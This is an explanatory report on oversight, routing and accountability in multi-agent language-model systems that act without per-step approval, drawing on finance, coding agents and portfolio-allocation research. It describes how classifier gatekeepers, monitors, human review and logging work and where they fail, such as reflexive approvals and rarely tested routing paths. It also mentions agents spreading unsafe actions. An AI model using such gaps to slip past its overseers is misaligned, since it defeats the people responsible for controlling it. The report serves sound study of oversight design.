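# Oversight, self-evaluation and accountability in multi-agent AI systems that act without approval of each step

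## What these systems are and what changes without approval of each step

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more language-model agents that exchange messages or results while working on one task. Companies and researchers use these systems to read documents, allocate portfolios, place trades and write software. Such systems have commonly paused for a person's approval before each action. A growing number now run without that approval, sometimes for hours, and the person sees a result, an alarm or nothing at all. People who build these systems or decide whether they may run then need other ways to catch mistakes, limit losses and establish who is responsible for them. Many of the clearest examples come from finance, because its losses are measured in money and its rules on responsibility are detailed.

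### Agents, tools and roles

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is ordinary software, such as a price lookup, a calculator or a command that sends an instruction to a broker. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step.

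Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the surrounding program (the "harness"), E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. A builder can change what a system may do without changing the model. For example, if the builder removes the broker command from H, the same M can only write about trading.

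Suppose a small fund has $100,000 and sets up three agents. The analyst agent reads a company's quarterly report and proposes buying its shares. The risk agent compares the proposal with what the fund already holds and can reduce the size of the purchase. The trader agent turns the remaining amount into an order, an instruction to a broker to buy or sell a stated quantity. Here the order is to buy 200 shares at no more than $50 each. Once the broker fills it at $50 a share, the fund has a $10,000 position in the company. A position is the amount of an asset that an investor holds, or owes after selling borrowed shares.

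An agent's role is its job, together with its instructions, tools and permissions. All three agents may run on the same model, and only the trader agent needs the broker command. An orchestrator is also needed to call the analyst first, hand its proposal to the risk agent and pass the outcome on. It can be a plain program with a fixed sequence or another agent that divides up the task as it goes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same team, with one agent analysing, another trading, and a supervising agent that coordinates them and resolves conflicts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one calls another like a tool, but have difficulty when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers.

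### Advising, acting and the place of the person

If the fund disconnects the broker command, its three agents can only recommend trades, and a person decides whether to place each order. With the command connected, the agents place orders themselves. Zhu and Cai locate this difference on a scale of delegated authority that runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of the world. The scale measures permission rather than skill, so a highly capable model can rank below a less capable one.

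Financial regulation draws a related line in a different place, between software that executes a client's own instructions and software that recommends investments or makes discretionary decisions (Bonabi, 2026, *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*). Bonabi, who founded a compliance-software company, argues that existing rules are adequate because traders have connected automated strategies to brokers for decades and AI only changes how they express them. That seems right for an instruction like "Buy $200 of Ford stock". It is less convincing for a standing instruction to look for opportunities overnight, where the client sets the aim and the model picks the trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, gives both as examples from a single product, so one customer's account can fall on both sides of the line.

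Under per-step approval, a trading agent prepares each order, shows it to a person, and sends it to the broker only if that person consents. This is the strictest version of what engineers call a human in the loop, an arrangement in which the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. In a looser version, the system waits only in stated circumstances, such as for orders above $5,000. Passing a decision to a person on such a condition is called escalation.

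With a human on the loop, the system sends orders without approval while a person watches and can stop it. The first bad order has usually gone out by the time anyone reacts. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. The button is little use if the person is asleep or is looking at a display that shows only the day's profit.

The third way is to review the orders afterwards. In the evening, someone reads the record of the day's orders, corrects the agents' instructions and perhaps sells what the system should not have bought. Because that sale is at the evening's price, review is better at limiting repeated mistakes than at reducing the loss from the first one.

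Per-step approval can also miss errors in the reasoning behind an action. Suppose the analyst agent reads a figure in thousands as a figure in millions. The risk agent receives only the resulting proposal to trade 200 shares at $50, finds that $10,000 is within the fund's limits and lets it through. The trade then looks ordinary to the person asked to approve it. Approval of an action covers the reasons for it only if the person can see those reasons and has time to check them.

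### Errors add up, and so does reading time

Take a task of 100 steps. Each step is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent of one another, and nothing corrects them. The probability that every step is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The average is one error per run, and nearly two runs in three contain at least one error. For 99% of runs to be free of errors, the error rate at each step would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

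Both assumptions are too simple for a real system. Some errors get corrected, for example when a program fails its test, a broker rejects a malformed order, or another agent objects. If such checks catch and repair half of the errors, the rate per step drops to 0.005 and the chance of a clean run rises to 0.61. Errors may also not be independent, particularly when several agents run on the same model and misread the same sentence in the same way. Errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs are clean, but a bad run can contain several mistakes that are consistent with each other, and agreement between the agents becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

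Having a person approve each step is another such check, but it takes a lot of time. Reviewing 2,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, more than two full working shifts without a break. At five seconds each it takes less than three hours, but five seconds is barely enough to read an order, let alone question it.

### Four more financial terms

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices to find out what it would have earned. Backtests are less reliable when the strategy uses a language model, because the model may have read during training what happened in the market over the test period. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found this kind of leakage, along with test periods that were short and fell in rising markets.

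Volatility measures how widely returns vary, usually as their standard deviation over a year. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and are independent from day to day, its yearly volatility is about 16%, because volatility grows with the square root of the number of trading days, and a year has about 252. Leverage means holding positions worth more than one's own money. At a leverage of two, a fund with $100,000 of its own money holds $200,000 of shares, so a 10% fall in the shares costs it $20,000, a fifth of its own money. Drawdown is the fall from an earlier peak to a later low. A fund that grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and then falls to $90,000 has a drawdown of 25%, though it is only 10% below its starting value.

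### Where role-based teams came from

Three frameworks from 2023 set the pattern. In CAMEL, two agents converse, one as a user who gives instructions and the other as an assistant who carries them out. AutoGen let developers build applications from conversations among agents, and *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the inspirations for the planner, executor and verifier arrangement now common in finance. MetaGPT imitated a software company, with agents as product manager, architect and engineer handing each other written documents. Two systems applied the idea to investing in 2024. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes one of them, FinCon, as having a manager agent that combines the analyst agents' work and makes the trading decisions. The other, *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024),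 modelled its structured documents on MetaGPT's and defined seven roles: four kinds of analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager. A bullish and a bearish researcher debate the analysts' reports, the trader makes a decision, a risk team debates it, and a "fund manager" approves and executes the trade. The fund manager is also an agent, so a box marked "approval" in a diagram of such a system may mean only that one model has accepted another's output.

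### Where agents act without step approval in 2026

Programming has moved furthest toward letting AI systems act without approval of each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that in March 2026 Claude Code, the company's coding agent, still asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The current documentation, Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode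 as the built-in default for interactive terminal and editor sessions in recent versions, whatever the plan.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users had come to approve prompts by reflex, accepting 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a careless click had no consequences for them, so a developer with a live database would probably be more careful than the result suggests. Even so, the gap is very wide. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

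*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. The lead acted as orchestrator, splitting and assigning the work. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. Dropping human approval is also less risky in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof checker rejects wrong steps and a rejected step harms nobody.

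A wrong trade costs money as soon as the broker fills it. On 29 September 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its app that can trade for a customer around the clock, and said it would release them later to eligible US customers. Customers approve each trade by default but can switch approval off at any time. The agent has access only to the money in a dedicated account. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that the customer bears the loss from a bad trade even when approvals are off. Customers with technical skills have been able to connect their own agents since May, and Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that allow such connections.

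More than 150,000 Robinhood customers have opened accounts for agents. The number whose agents trade without approval may be lower, because many customers may have left the approval setting on. The sums are small so far. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites a July filing that reported nearly 100,000 accounts with a little over $100 million in total, or roughly $1,000 each. Robinhood also reports that agents call its tools almost 30 million times a day, though a call may only fetch a price. That is about 200 calls a day per account, and a customer who spent 30 seconds reading each one would need 100 minutes a day. The approval setting covers only trades, so even when it is on, customers don't see most of what the agent reads and computes before a trade.

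In the crypto experiment DX Terminal Pro, users funded accounts called vaults and configured an agent for each. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) stresses that only the agents executed trades. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, count 3,505 vaults trading real ether for 21 days in February and March 2026, with about 300,000 actions recorded on the blockchain. That is about four actions per vault per day, which an owner could have approved in two minutes, so volume cannot explain the absence of approval. The organisers left approval out by design. The model was called 12 to 15 times an hour, so an order might well have been out of date by the time a sleeping owner woke up to approve it.

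These agents did not trade well on their own. Across the event and a later, smaller fleet, Barton and colleagues found that 43.2% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but about half of those still closed at a loss. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and concluded that open platforms had let naive or speculative agents launch before robust standards for autonomy existed.

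Robinhood's and DX Terminal Pro's agents each work alone for a customer, without separate analyst, risk and trading roles. The evidence on teams with such roles comes largely from research systems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies published up to September 2026 and found 80 systems, including both single agents and teams, that produced tradable actions and had been tested in a backtest, simulation, benchmark or live market.

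## Choosing the roles, the structure and the routing

One agent could do all the work of the small fund's analyst, risk and trader agents if it had their instructions and tools. Splitting the work needs a reason, because every extra agent uses tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write and providers charge for), and a message between agents carries only part of what its sender has read.

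### One agent or several

To find out when a team helps, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, arranging each model in five structures. They first posted the results in December 2025 and later extended them to 260 configurations, a configuration being one model in one structure on one benchmark. Prompts, tools and the budget for reasoning (about 4,800 tokens per attempt) stayed the same throughout, so that differences in score would come from the structure. The five structures were:

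- A single agent does the whole task and keeps the full history in its own input.
- Three independent agents work without exchanging messages, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands work to three agents, reads what they return and combines it, over at most five rounds. The three never write to each other.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds, each reading all the others, and settle on an answer by consensus.
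- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between the workers.

The table gives the average share of tasks solved in three of these structures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Planning (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Office tasks | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Web research | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
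| Fixing software | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The finance benchmark has 50 questions that each typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. The centralized team scored 0.631 and a single agent scored 0.349, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 81%. The decentralized and hybrid teams scored nearly as high as the centralized one. Independent agents gained about 20 points over a single agent, so most of the improvement came from having three agents work separately rather than from coordinating them. On the planning benchmark, every team did worse than one agent, from 39% worse for the hybrid team to 70% worse for independent agents. Averaged over all six benchmarks and all four team structures, adding agents lowered the score by 0.3%.

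Kim and colleagues examined the traces, the stored records of the runs, to explain the contrast. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. In the centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third crafted the wall. Only the third did anything useful, and the messages used tokens that a single agent would have spent on the problem. On the finance questions, the single agent struggled. It searched the news, then the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then followed leads one after another without investigating broadly enough. The centralized team assigned news and regulation to one agent, the filings to a second and the effects on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined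 their findings.

A separate role therefore makes sense when it has its own material to read and does not have to wait for other roles. The small fund could reasonably have three analysts reading different documents. Splitting the trader's job so that one agent picks the price, another picks the quantity and a third sends the order would mostly add messages, because each step depends on the one before.

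Teams also use more tokens than the matched budgets suggest. The centralized teams had almost the same average success rate as single agents, but they scored 21.5 on the paper's measure of successes per thousand tokens, against 67.7 for single agents. The matching seems to have left out many of the tokens that teams use for messages, and a team's total use was probably about three times a single agent's.

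When one agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to help little or do harm. Of the general patterns in the data, this one held up best under the statistical checks. On the software benchmark, where a single agent scored 0.52, all four team structures did slightly worse. The pattern has exceptions. On office tasks, the decentralized team scored 0.66, compared with 0.63 for a single agent.

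The nine models date from 2025, and a stronger model passes the 45% mark on more tasks. Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, which fits the pattern. *Learning What to Retain* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) provides a partial independent check. On five sets of mathematics, programming and knowledge questions, one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.8% when prompted to reason step by step, and between 74.4% and 75.1% in three fixed layouts of six agents. Those questions need few tools and the model dates from 2024, so the results support the general pattern more than the exact threshold.

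Two smaller experiments tested team size and where to put the best model. In teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralized teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The 44-agent allocation system in the next section is much larger than any of these teams. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did two to five percentage points better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families. Teams with strong models in every role did better still.

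### Two measures of error

The same study contains two figures for how far teams multiply errors, and they differ by more than a factor of ten. The task-level figure compares failure rates. If P is the share of tasks solved, the error rate is E = 1 − P, and

A_task = E_team / E_single

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report give somewhat lower values. Independent teams solved 37.0% of the tasks and single agents solved 46.6%, so independent teams failed about a fifth more often (63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18). Centralized teams solved 46.3% and failed about as often as single agents (a ratio of 1.01).

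The other figure is an estimate, based on token counts in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for independent teams. The introduction and conclusion both give the 4.4 and 17.2, but these values don't compare numbers of wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so 17 times as many wrong answers would mean a failure rate of about 900%, which is impossible.

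The trace estimate is hard to interpret and is weak grounds for choosing a structure. Independent agents have the highest value, yet they have no coordination failures under the study's classification of errors, because they never coordinate. The estimate also has no significant effect on success once the statistical analysis accounts for other properties of the structures.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful to a builder. Single agents lost track of earlier information in 16% to 25% of cases, and centralized teams in 8%. Single agents made numerical errors in 21% to 24% of cases, centralized teams in 18%, and hybrid teams in 26%. An orchestrator that reads every agent's work is evidently much better at catching omissions than numerical errors, which are the errors that would hurt a fund most.

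### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues also fitted a 20-parameter equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the equation explained about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373). Capability, number of tools and number of agents alone explained 36% (R² = 0.360), so the measures of coordination added very little.

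The equation did better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It identified the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random guess and 54% for a rule based on capability alone, but these configurations came from the same benchmarks used to fit the equation. For each of the three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid structure would do best, with a score of 0.56. The hybrid teams actually scored between 0.39 and 0.44, and a centralized or decentralized team did best each time.

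A builder with a new task will learn more by running a single agent and one or two teams on it, though small samples can mislead. With 20 tasks per configuration, as in the software and command-line benchmarks, each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. With 50 tasks, the uncertainty is still about 14 points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one in finance but not a gain of a few points.

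### From a fixed pipeline to a learned router

A system with several agents needs a way to choose which one works next. The simplest way is a fixed pipeline, like the small fund's sequence of analyst, risk agent and trader. Written rules can add branches, such as sending a bank's report to an analyst agent with instructions for banks, or calling a second risk agent for orders above $5,000. A person can still list every possible path before the system runs.

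A language model acting as orchestrator can instead read the work so far and choose the next agent, which lets the system handle situations that no rule covers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal-Agent-Selection*, object that such orchestrators often order the agents inconsistently and that their reasoning is opaque. They also gave five agents different parts of a patient's record and had them predict where the patient would go after leaving hospital. Running the same five agents in a different order changed the accuracy considerably with all four models they tried.

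A learned router replaces the orchestrator's judgment with a small trained network that scores the available agents or models and picks from those with the highest scores. Its choices can be cheaper and more consistent, but it gives scores without reasons. Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, rate written rules as cheap and easy to interpret, and learned routing as costly and hard to interpret. They say uncontrolled randomness in routing may be an unacceptable risk in medicine and finance. Their system divides the question, assigns the agents and merges the answers by fixed rules. It can optionally favor agents that have performed well, using a running average that gives more weight to recent results.

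Someone has to judge which answers were right before that running average can be calculated. Zhou and Chan acknowledge this and expect live systems to need a substitute signal. In trading, the natural substitute is profit, which is known late and depends heavily on luck. Fixed rules also make only the route repeatable, since the model at each stop may still answer differently the next time.

### MasRouter's three choices

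A widely used starting point for learned routing in teams is the system of Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MasRouter*. Given a task, it assembles a team in three steps:

1. It picks a collaboration mode, such as a chain, a tree or a debate. It also sets the number of agents by estimating the task's difficulty between 0 and 1, multiplying by the maximum team size and rounding up. A difficulty of 0.4 and a maximum of six give 2.4, hence three agents.
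2. It fills the roles one at a time, and each choice depends on those already made. Once the team has a programmer, for example, a tester becomes a more likely next choice.
3. It chooses a language model for each role from a pool of models with different prices and strengths.

Training adjusts all three steps together so as to maximise the expected value of

U(S; Q, a) − λ · C(S; Q)

Here S is the team, Q the task and a the known correct answer. U measures how well the team did, C is what it cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a correct answer counts as 1 and λ is 1 per dollar. A team that is right 85% of the time at $0.05 per task scores 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, while a team that is right 80% of the time at $0.02 per task scores 0.78. If λ is 3, the scores become 0.70 and 0.74, so the cheaper team scores higher.

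In effect, λ sets the dollar value of a correct answer. At λ = 3, one more correct answer is worth about 33 cents. That may be adequate for exercises, but in the fund a wrong answer can lead to a $10,000 position. The objective also has no term for the size of the harm, so if U records only whether an answer is right, a $10 loss counts the same as a $10,000 loss. Someone adapting such a router for finance would have to include expected losses in U or not use the router for decisions that could lose a lot of money.

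In its own tests, MasRouter beat the best earlier router, which picks one model per question, by an average of 3.5%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it cut the cost from $0.363 to $0.185. Rajib and colleagues later retested it with their own pool of models. The teams it chose averaged 74.3% accuracy, slightly below the 74.8% of the single 32-billion-parameter model with step-by-step prompting.

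### Routers that choose again at every turn

MasRouter makes all its choices before the first agent starts, so the team cannot add a legal specialist if the analyst later discovers that half the report concerns a lawsuit. Three systems from 2026 choose again as the work proceeds.

The router in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Orchestrating Intelligence*, picks one or more roles at each turn, then a small, medium or large model for each role. It can stop early and always stops after four turns. Training uses the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The penalty for cost rises with confidence, which pushes the router toward smaller models when confidence is high. The system averaged 78.2% on five benchmarks, against 70.6% for MasRouter with the same pool of models.

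Letting the router choose the model size mainly saved money. Accuracy on medical exam questions was 79.0% with routing and 81.5% when the researchers forced every role to use the large model, but routing cost 43% less. The researchers also state that safety was not a central aim of the design and that interaction between agents can spread or amplify unsafe actions.

Rajib and colleagues address a different problem, the growing amount of earlier work that each new agent must read. At every step, their router picks a role and a model, selects which earlier results the agent will receive, and then decides whether to store the new result and whether to stop. They compared this with MasRouter, which uses only the original task, and with a router that passes on the whole history. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, MasRouter reached 66.0%, the full history 70.3% and the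 selective memory 70.6%. The selective version cost 40% less than the full history. The gain in accuracy over MasRouter therefore came from responding to progress, while passing on fewer results reduced the cost.

In one of their ablations, picking roles at random lowered accuracy on the same problems by about two points, compared with 14 points for picking models at random.

In *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026), a coordinating agent picks the role and a router picks the model. The router estimates how much of the task is done and how much progress each model would add. It gives progress more weight when much of the task remains, and it penalises models that use a lot of time and energy more heavily as the task uses up its budget for them. On 200 short programming tasks, it solved 79.4% within the energy budget, against 67.8% for MasRouter. The largest model in the pool, used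 alone at every step, solved 93.9% and exceeded the budget by only 7%. Whether the router is an improvement depends on how strict the energy limit is, and a fund would surely accept a 7% overrun to solve another 14.5 percentage points of the tasks.

In each of these comparisons, researchers tested their own system against someone else's, usually on questions with a known answer. Kim and colleagues warn that results on such questions transfer poorly to multi-step work in a changing environment, where errors build up. None of the three systems had to place an order or change anything outside the test.

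### Dynamic routing for financial documents

*Parallelism Meets Adaptiveness* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to a fund's daily work. It reads 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed US companies submit to the SEC. An orchestrator splits a filing into subtasks and sends them to agents that extract risks, summarise results or answer compliance questions. An agent that meets a difficult legal paragraph can pass it to a compliance agent. A later agent that finds two different figures for the company's debt can send the work back.

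When the orchestrator's confidence in a subtask falls below a set threshold, it gives the same subtask to several agents at once. An evaluator, which is also a language model, then scores each output:

score = 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × coherence + 0.2 × relevance

Factuality is the share of the output's claims that the retrieved text supports. Coherence is the evaluator's rating of the argument, and relevance measures how close the output is in meaning to the question. The system forwards the highest-scoring output and keeps the others for later audit.

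The weights give factuality less influence than they appear to. An output with nine of its ten claims supported, coherence of 0.6 and relevance of 0.7 scores 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.77. A smoother output with only seven of ten claims supported, coherence of 0.95 and relevance of 0.9 scores higher, at about 0.82. A builder could avoid this by rejecting any output below a minimum level of factuality before comparing the rest. The measure also doesn't penalise omissions, so an output that makes only two safe claims gets full marks for factuality.

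Xia and colleagues compared three versions of the system. With fixed roles and a fixed order, it answered 74% of the compliance questions correctly. Adding dynamic routing and the option to send work back raised this to 88%, and adding parallel attempts raised it to 94%. In one example, the question was whether a company had off-balance-sheet arrangements, which are obligations that do not appear among its recorded debts. The fixed version missed them, the second gave a partial answer, and the full system found them and put the amount at $150 million.

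The averages cover only five filings, so the exact percentages mean little. The order of the gains is plausible, though, and most of the improvement came before the parallel attempts. Those attempts start only when the orchestrator's confidence is low, so a figure that it misreads with high confidence goes to one agent and gets no second reading. Even when agents do run in parallel, they may make the same error if they use the same model.

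### What dynamic routing costs oversight

With a fixed pipeline, a tester knows which agents will run and in what order. With dynamic routing the path becomes known only during the run, and the number of possible paths grows very quickly. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues count them for N agents, each working at most once, when the run may end after any step:

Paths(N) = Σ N! / (N − K)!, summed over K from 1 to N

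There are 15 possible paths through three agents, 325 through five and almost 10 million through ten. If the router also chooses among four models for each of the five agents, the number of paths rises from 325 to 157,780. The turn-by-turn routers can call the same role again, which adds more paths.

Most of these paths will rarely or never occur, so a tester can cover the common ones by sampling runs, but sampling can easily miss the rare ones. A path that the router takes once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in a test of 500 runs (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), yet in a live system with 1,000 runs a day it will come up about once a day. It may also come up in the unusual circumstances that make a mistake serious.

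A router that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version a tester approved. PROGROUTER, for example, updates its predictions while it works and, with a small, declining probability, picks a model at random to collect new data. A deployer can freeze the router after testing and retest it after each update. Li and colleagues advise monitoring routing patterns across types of task and keeping human oversight.

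Fixing part of the route makes the problem much smaller. The fund could let an orchestrator choose freely among analysts while ordinary software ensures that every proposal passes through the risk agent before it reaches the trader. The tester can then check that last part of the route thoroughly, whatever happened earlier. The fund gives up some flexibility where it has least use for it.

For the rest of the route, people can reconstruct what happened only if the system logs every routing decision as it makes it. Each entry must include the information the router had, the options and their scores, the choice, and the versions of the router and the chosen model. If the system uses a selective memory, the log must also record which earlier results the agent received and keep the ones the memory discarded, since an agent may have approved a trade because a warning never reached it. If the system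 runs parallel attempts, the log should include the losing outputs and their scores. If the router explores by making some choices at random, the log should mark those choices.

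## How 44 agents allocate a portfolio, and how other designs differ

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a team of 44 agents that go through six steps in the same order every time. They do strategic asset allocation, which means deciding how much of a fund to hold over the long term in shares, government bonds, gold and other broad asset classes. Institutions typically do this two to four times a year. Their staff often have time for only one method of building the portfolio, while the agents try 21 in a run that takes minutes.

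The paper works through a single run from March 2026, which Ang and colleagues offer as an illustration, not as evidence of performance. They warn that a later run for the same date could give different numbers, and that leakage from the models' training data rules out a clean backtest. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, a New York firm in this business, so they have a commercial interest in the design.

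### From a policy statement to 21 portfolios

People write the investment policy statement, which sets out an institution's goals, the risk it accepts and the assets it may hold. The example statement permits 18 asset classes: six kinds of shares, eight kinds of bonds, property trusts, gold, commodities and cash. The objective is a return of 3 to 4 percentage points above inflation, with volatility between 8% and 12% and a drawdown of at most 25%. The statement also caps tracking error, the yearly standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's returns and a benchmark's, at 6%. The benchmark is 60% shares and 40% bonds.

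The agents do everything that follows:

1. A macro agent reads economic data and news and classifies the economy as expansion, late-cycle, recession or recovery. In March 2026 it chose late-cycle and put the probability of a recession at 25% to 35%.
2. Eighteen asset-class agents work in parallel. Each estimates the return and volatility of one class and writes a memo on it.
3. A covariance agent estimates how the classes move together, which for 18 classes means 153 pairwise correlations.
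4. Twenty-one portfolio-construction agents each build a portfolio from these estimates by a different method.
5. A risk agent writes a standard report on every portfolio. The 21 agents then review one another's work and vote, and the top five revise their proposals.
6. A final agent, which the paper calls the chief investment officer (CIO) agent, combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the fund's board.

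One more agent, which rewrites the others' instructions between runs, brings the total to 44.

Python programs do all the arithmetic, while the language models interpret, judge and write. The models' judgment can still change the results substantially. For US growth shares, the published estimates of the yearly return ranged from 3.2%, based on current earnings, to 13.3%, based on past returns, and their weighted average was 8.2%. The asset-class agent then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that scores, compares or accepts a model's output. It gave 60% of the weight to methods based on current valuations and 5% to the method based on past returns, and chose an estimate of 6.2%.

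This scepticism about expensive shares appears to come largely from the judge's instructions, although Ang and colleagues say it emerges from the judging procedure and is not hard-coded. According to their appendix, the judge is instructed to lean toward valuation methods late in the cycle, and also when shares cost more than 30 times earnings. US growth shares cost about 31 times earnings, so the second instruction applied. The final estimate must lie between the lowest and highest candidates, but here the judge could still choose anything within a range of ten percentage points.

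The macro agent's classification influences the return estimates, the scoring of the portfolios, the balance between votes and metrics, and the final agent's choice of how to combine the portfolios. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a critique on the blog of an association of investment professionals, warns of this kind of cascade, in which later agents treat an early mistake as fact. Using 21 methods only partly reduces this risk. Equal weighting, for instance, ignores the state of the economy, but the agents then judge the equal-weight portfolio by criteria that depend on it.

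### The vote

Nineteen of the construction agents use established methods. Equal weight puts the same amount into each class, and market-cap weight allocates in proportion to the size of each market. Risk parity gives every class the same share of the total risk. Maximum diversification combines assets so that their ups and downs offset each other as much as possible. Black–Litterman starts from the returns that market weights imply and adjusts them for the investor's forecasts.

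The other two agents have more freedom. A researcher agent searches the literature for a method not on the list. In this run it proposed maximum entropy, which spreads the money as evenly as possible while keeping a minimum Sharpe ratio (return above that of cash, divided by volatility). The "adversarial diversifier" runs last and builds the portfolio that differs most from the average of the other 20 while keeping a Sharpe ratio at least 75% of the best available.

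Each agent reviews two portfolios, one from its own family of methods and one from another family. That makes 42 reviews, compared with 420 if every agent reviewed every other. Every agent can read all the reviews before voting. Each gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to its top five portfolios and takes 2 points from the one it considers worst, and it cannot rank its own. Each ballot therefore adds a net 13 points, so the 21 ballots add 273, which matches the sum of the published totals.

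Maximum diversification received 96 points out of a possible 100, so at least 16 of the 20 other agents must have ranked it first. Eighteen agents flagged the adversarial diversifier as the worst, which gave it −36 points.

The system then blends the votes with a score for metrics, which covers the backtested Sharpe ratio, compliance with the policy statement, diversification, fit with the state of the economy, sensitivity to estimation errors and use of the return forecasts. It first rescales both columns to run from 0 to 1:

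rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

composite = 0.4 × rescaled vote + 0.6 × rescaled metrics

Black–Litterman had 76 points and a metric score of 0.551. The votes ran from −36 to 96 and the metric scores from 0.205 to 0.553, which gives:

- vote: (76 + 36) / 132 = 0.848
- metrics: (0.551 − 0.205) / 0.348 = 0.994
- composite: 0.4 × 0.848 + 0.6 × 0.994 = 0.936

The figure above is the published one. The table lists the five highest-ranked methods, the five lowest-ranked, and each one's share of the final portfolio.

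| Method | Votes | Composite | Rank | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum diversification | 96 | 1.000 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Black–Litterman | 76 | 0.936 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Risk parity | 42 | 0.750 | 3 | 5.1% |
| Hierarchical risk parity | 41 | 0.737 | 4 | 5.3% |
| Tail risk parity | 22 | 0.702 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Minimum correlation | 0 | 0.368 | 17 | 3.5% |
| Volatility targeting | 0 | 0.280 | 18 | 6.7% |
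| Market-cap weight | 0 | 0.191 | 19 | 11.1% |
| CVaR minimization | −6 | 0.150 | 20 | 4.2% |
| Adversarial diversifier | −36 | 0.000 | 21 | 2.7% |

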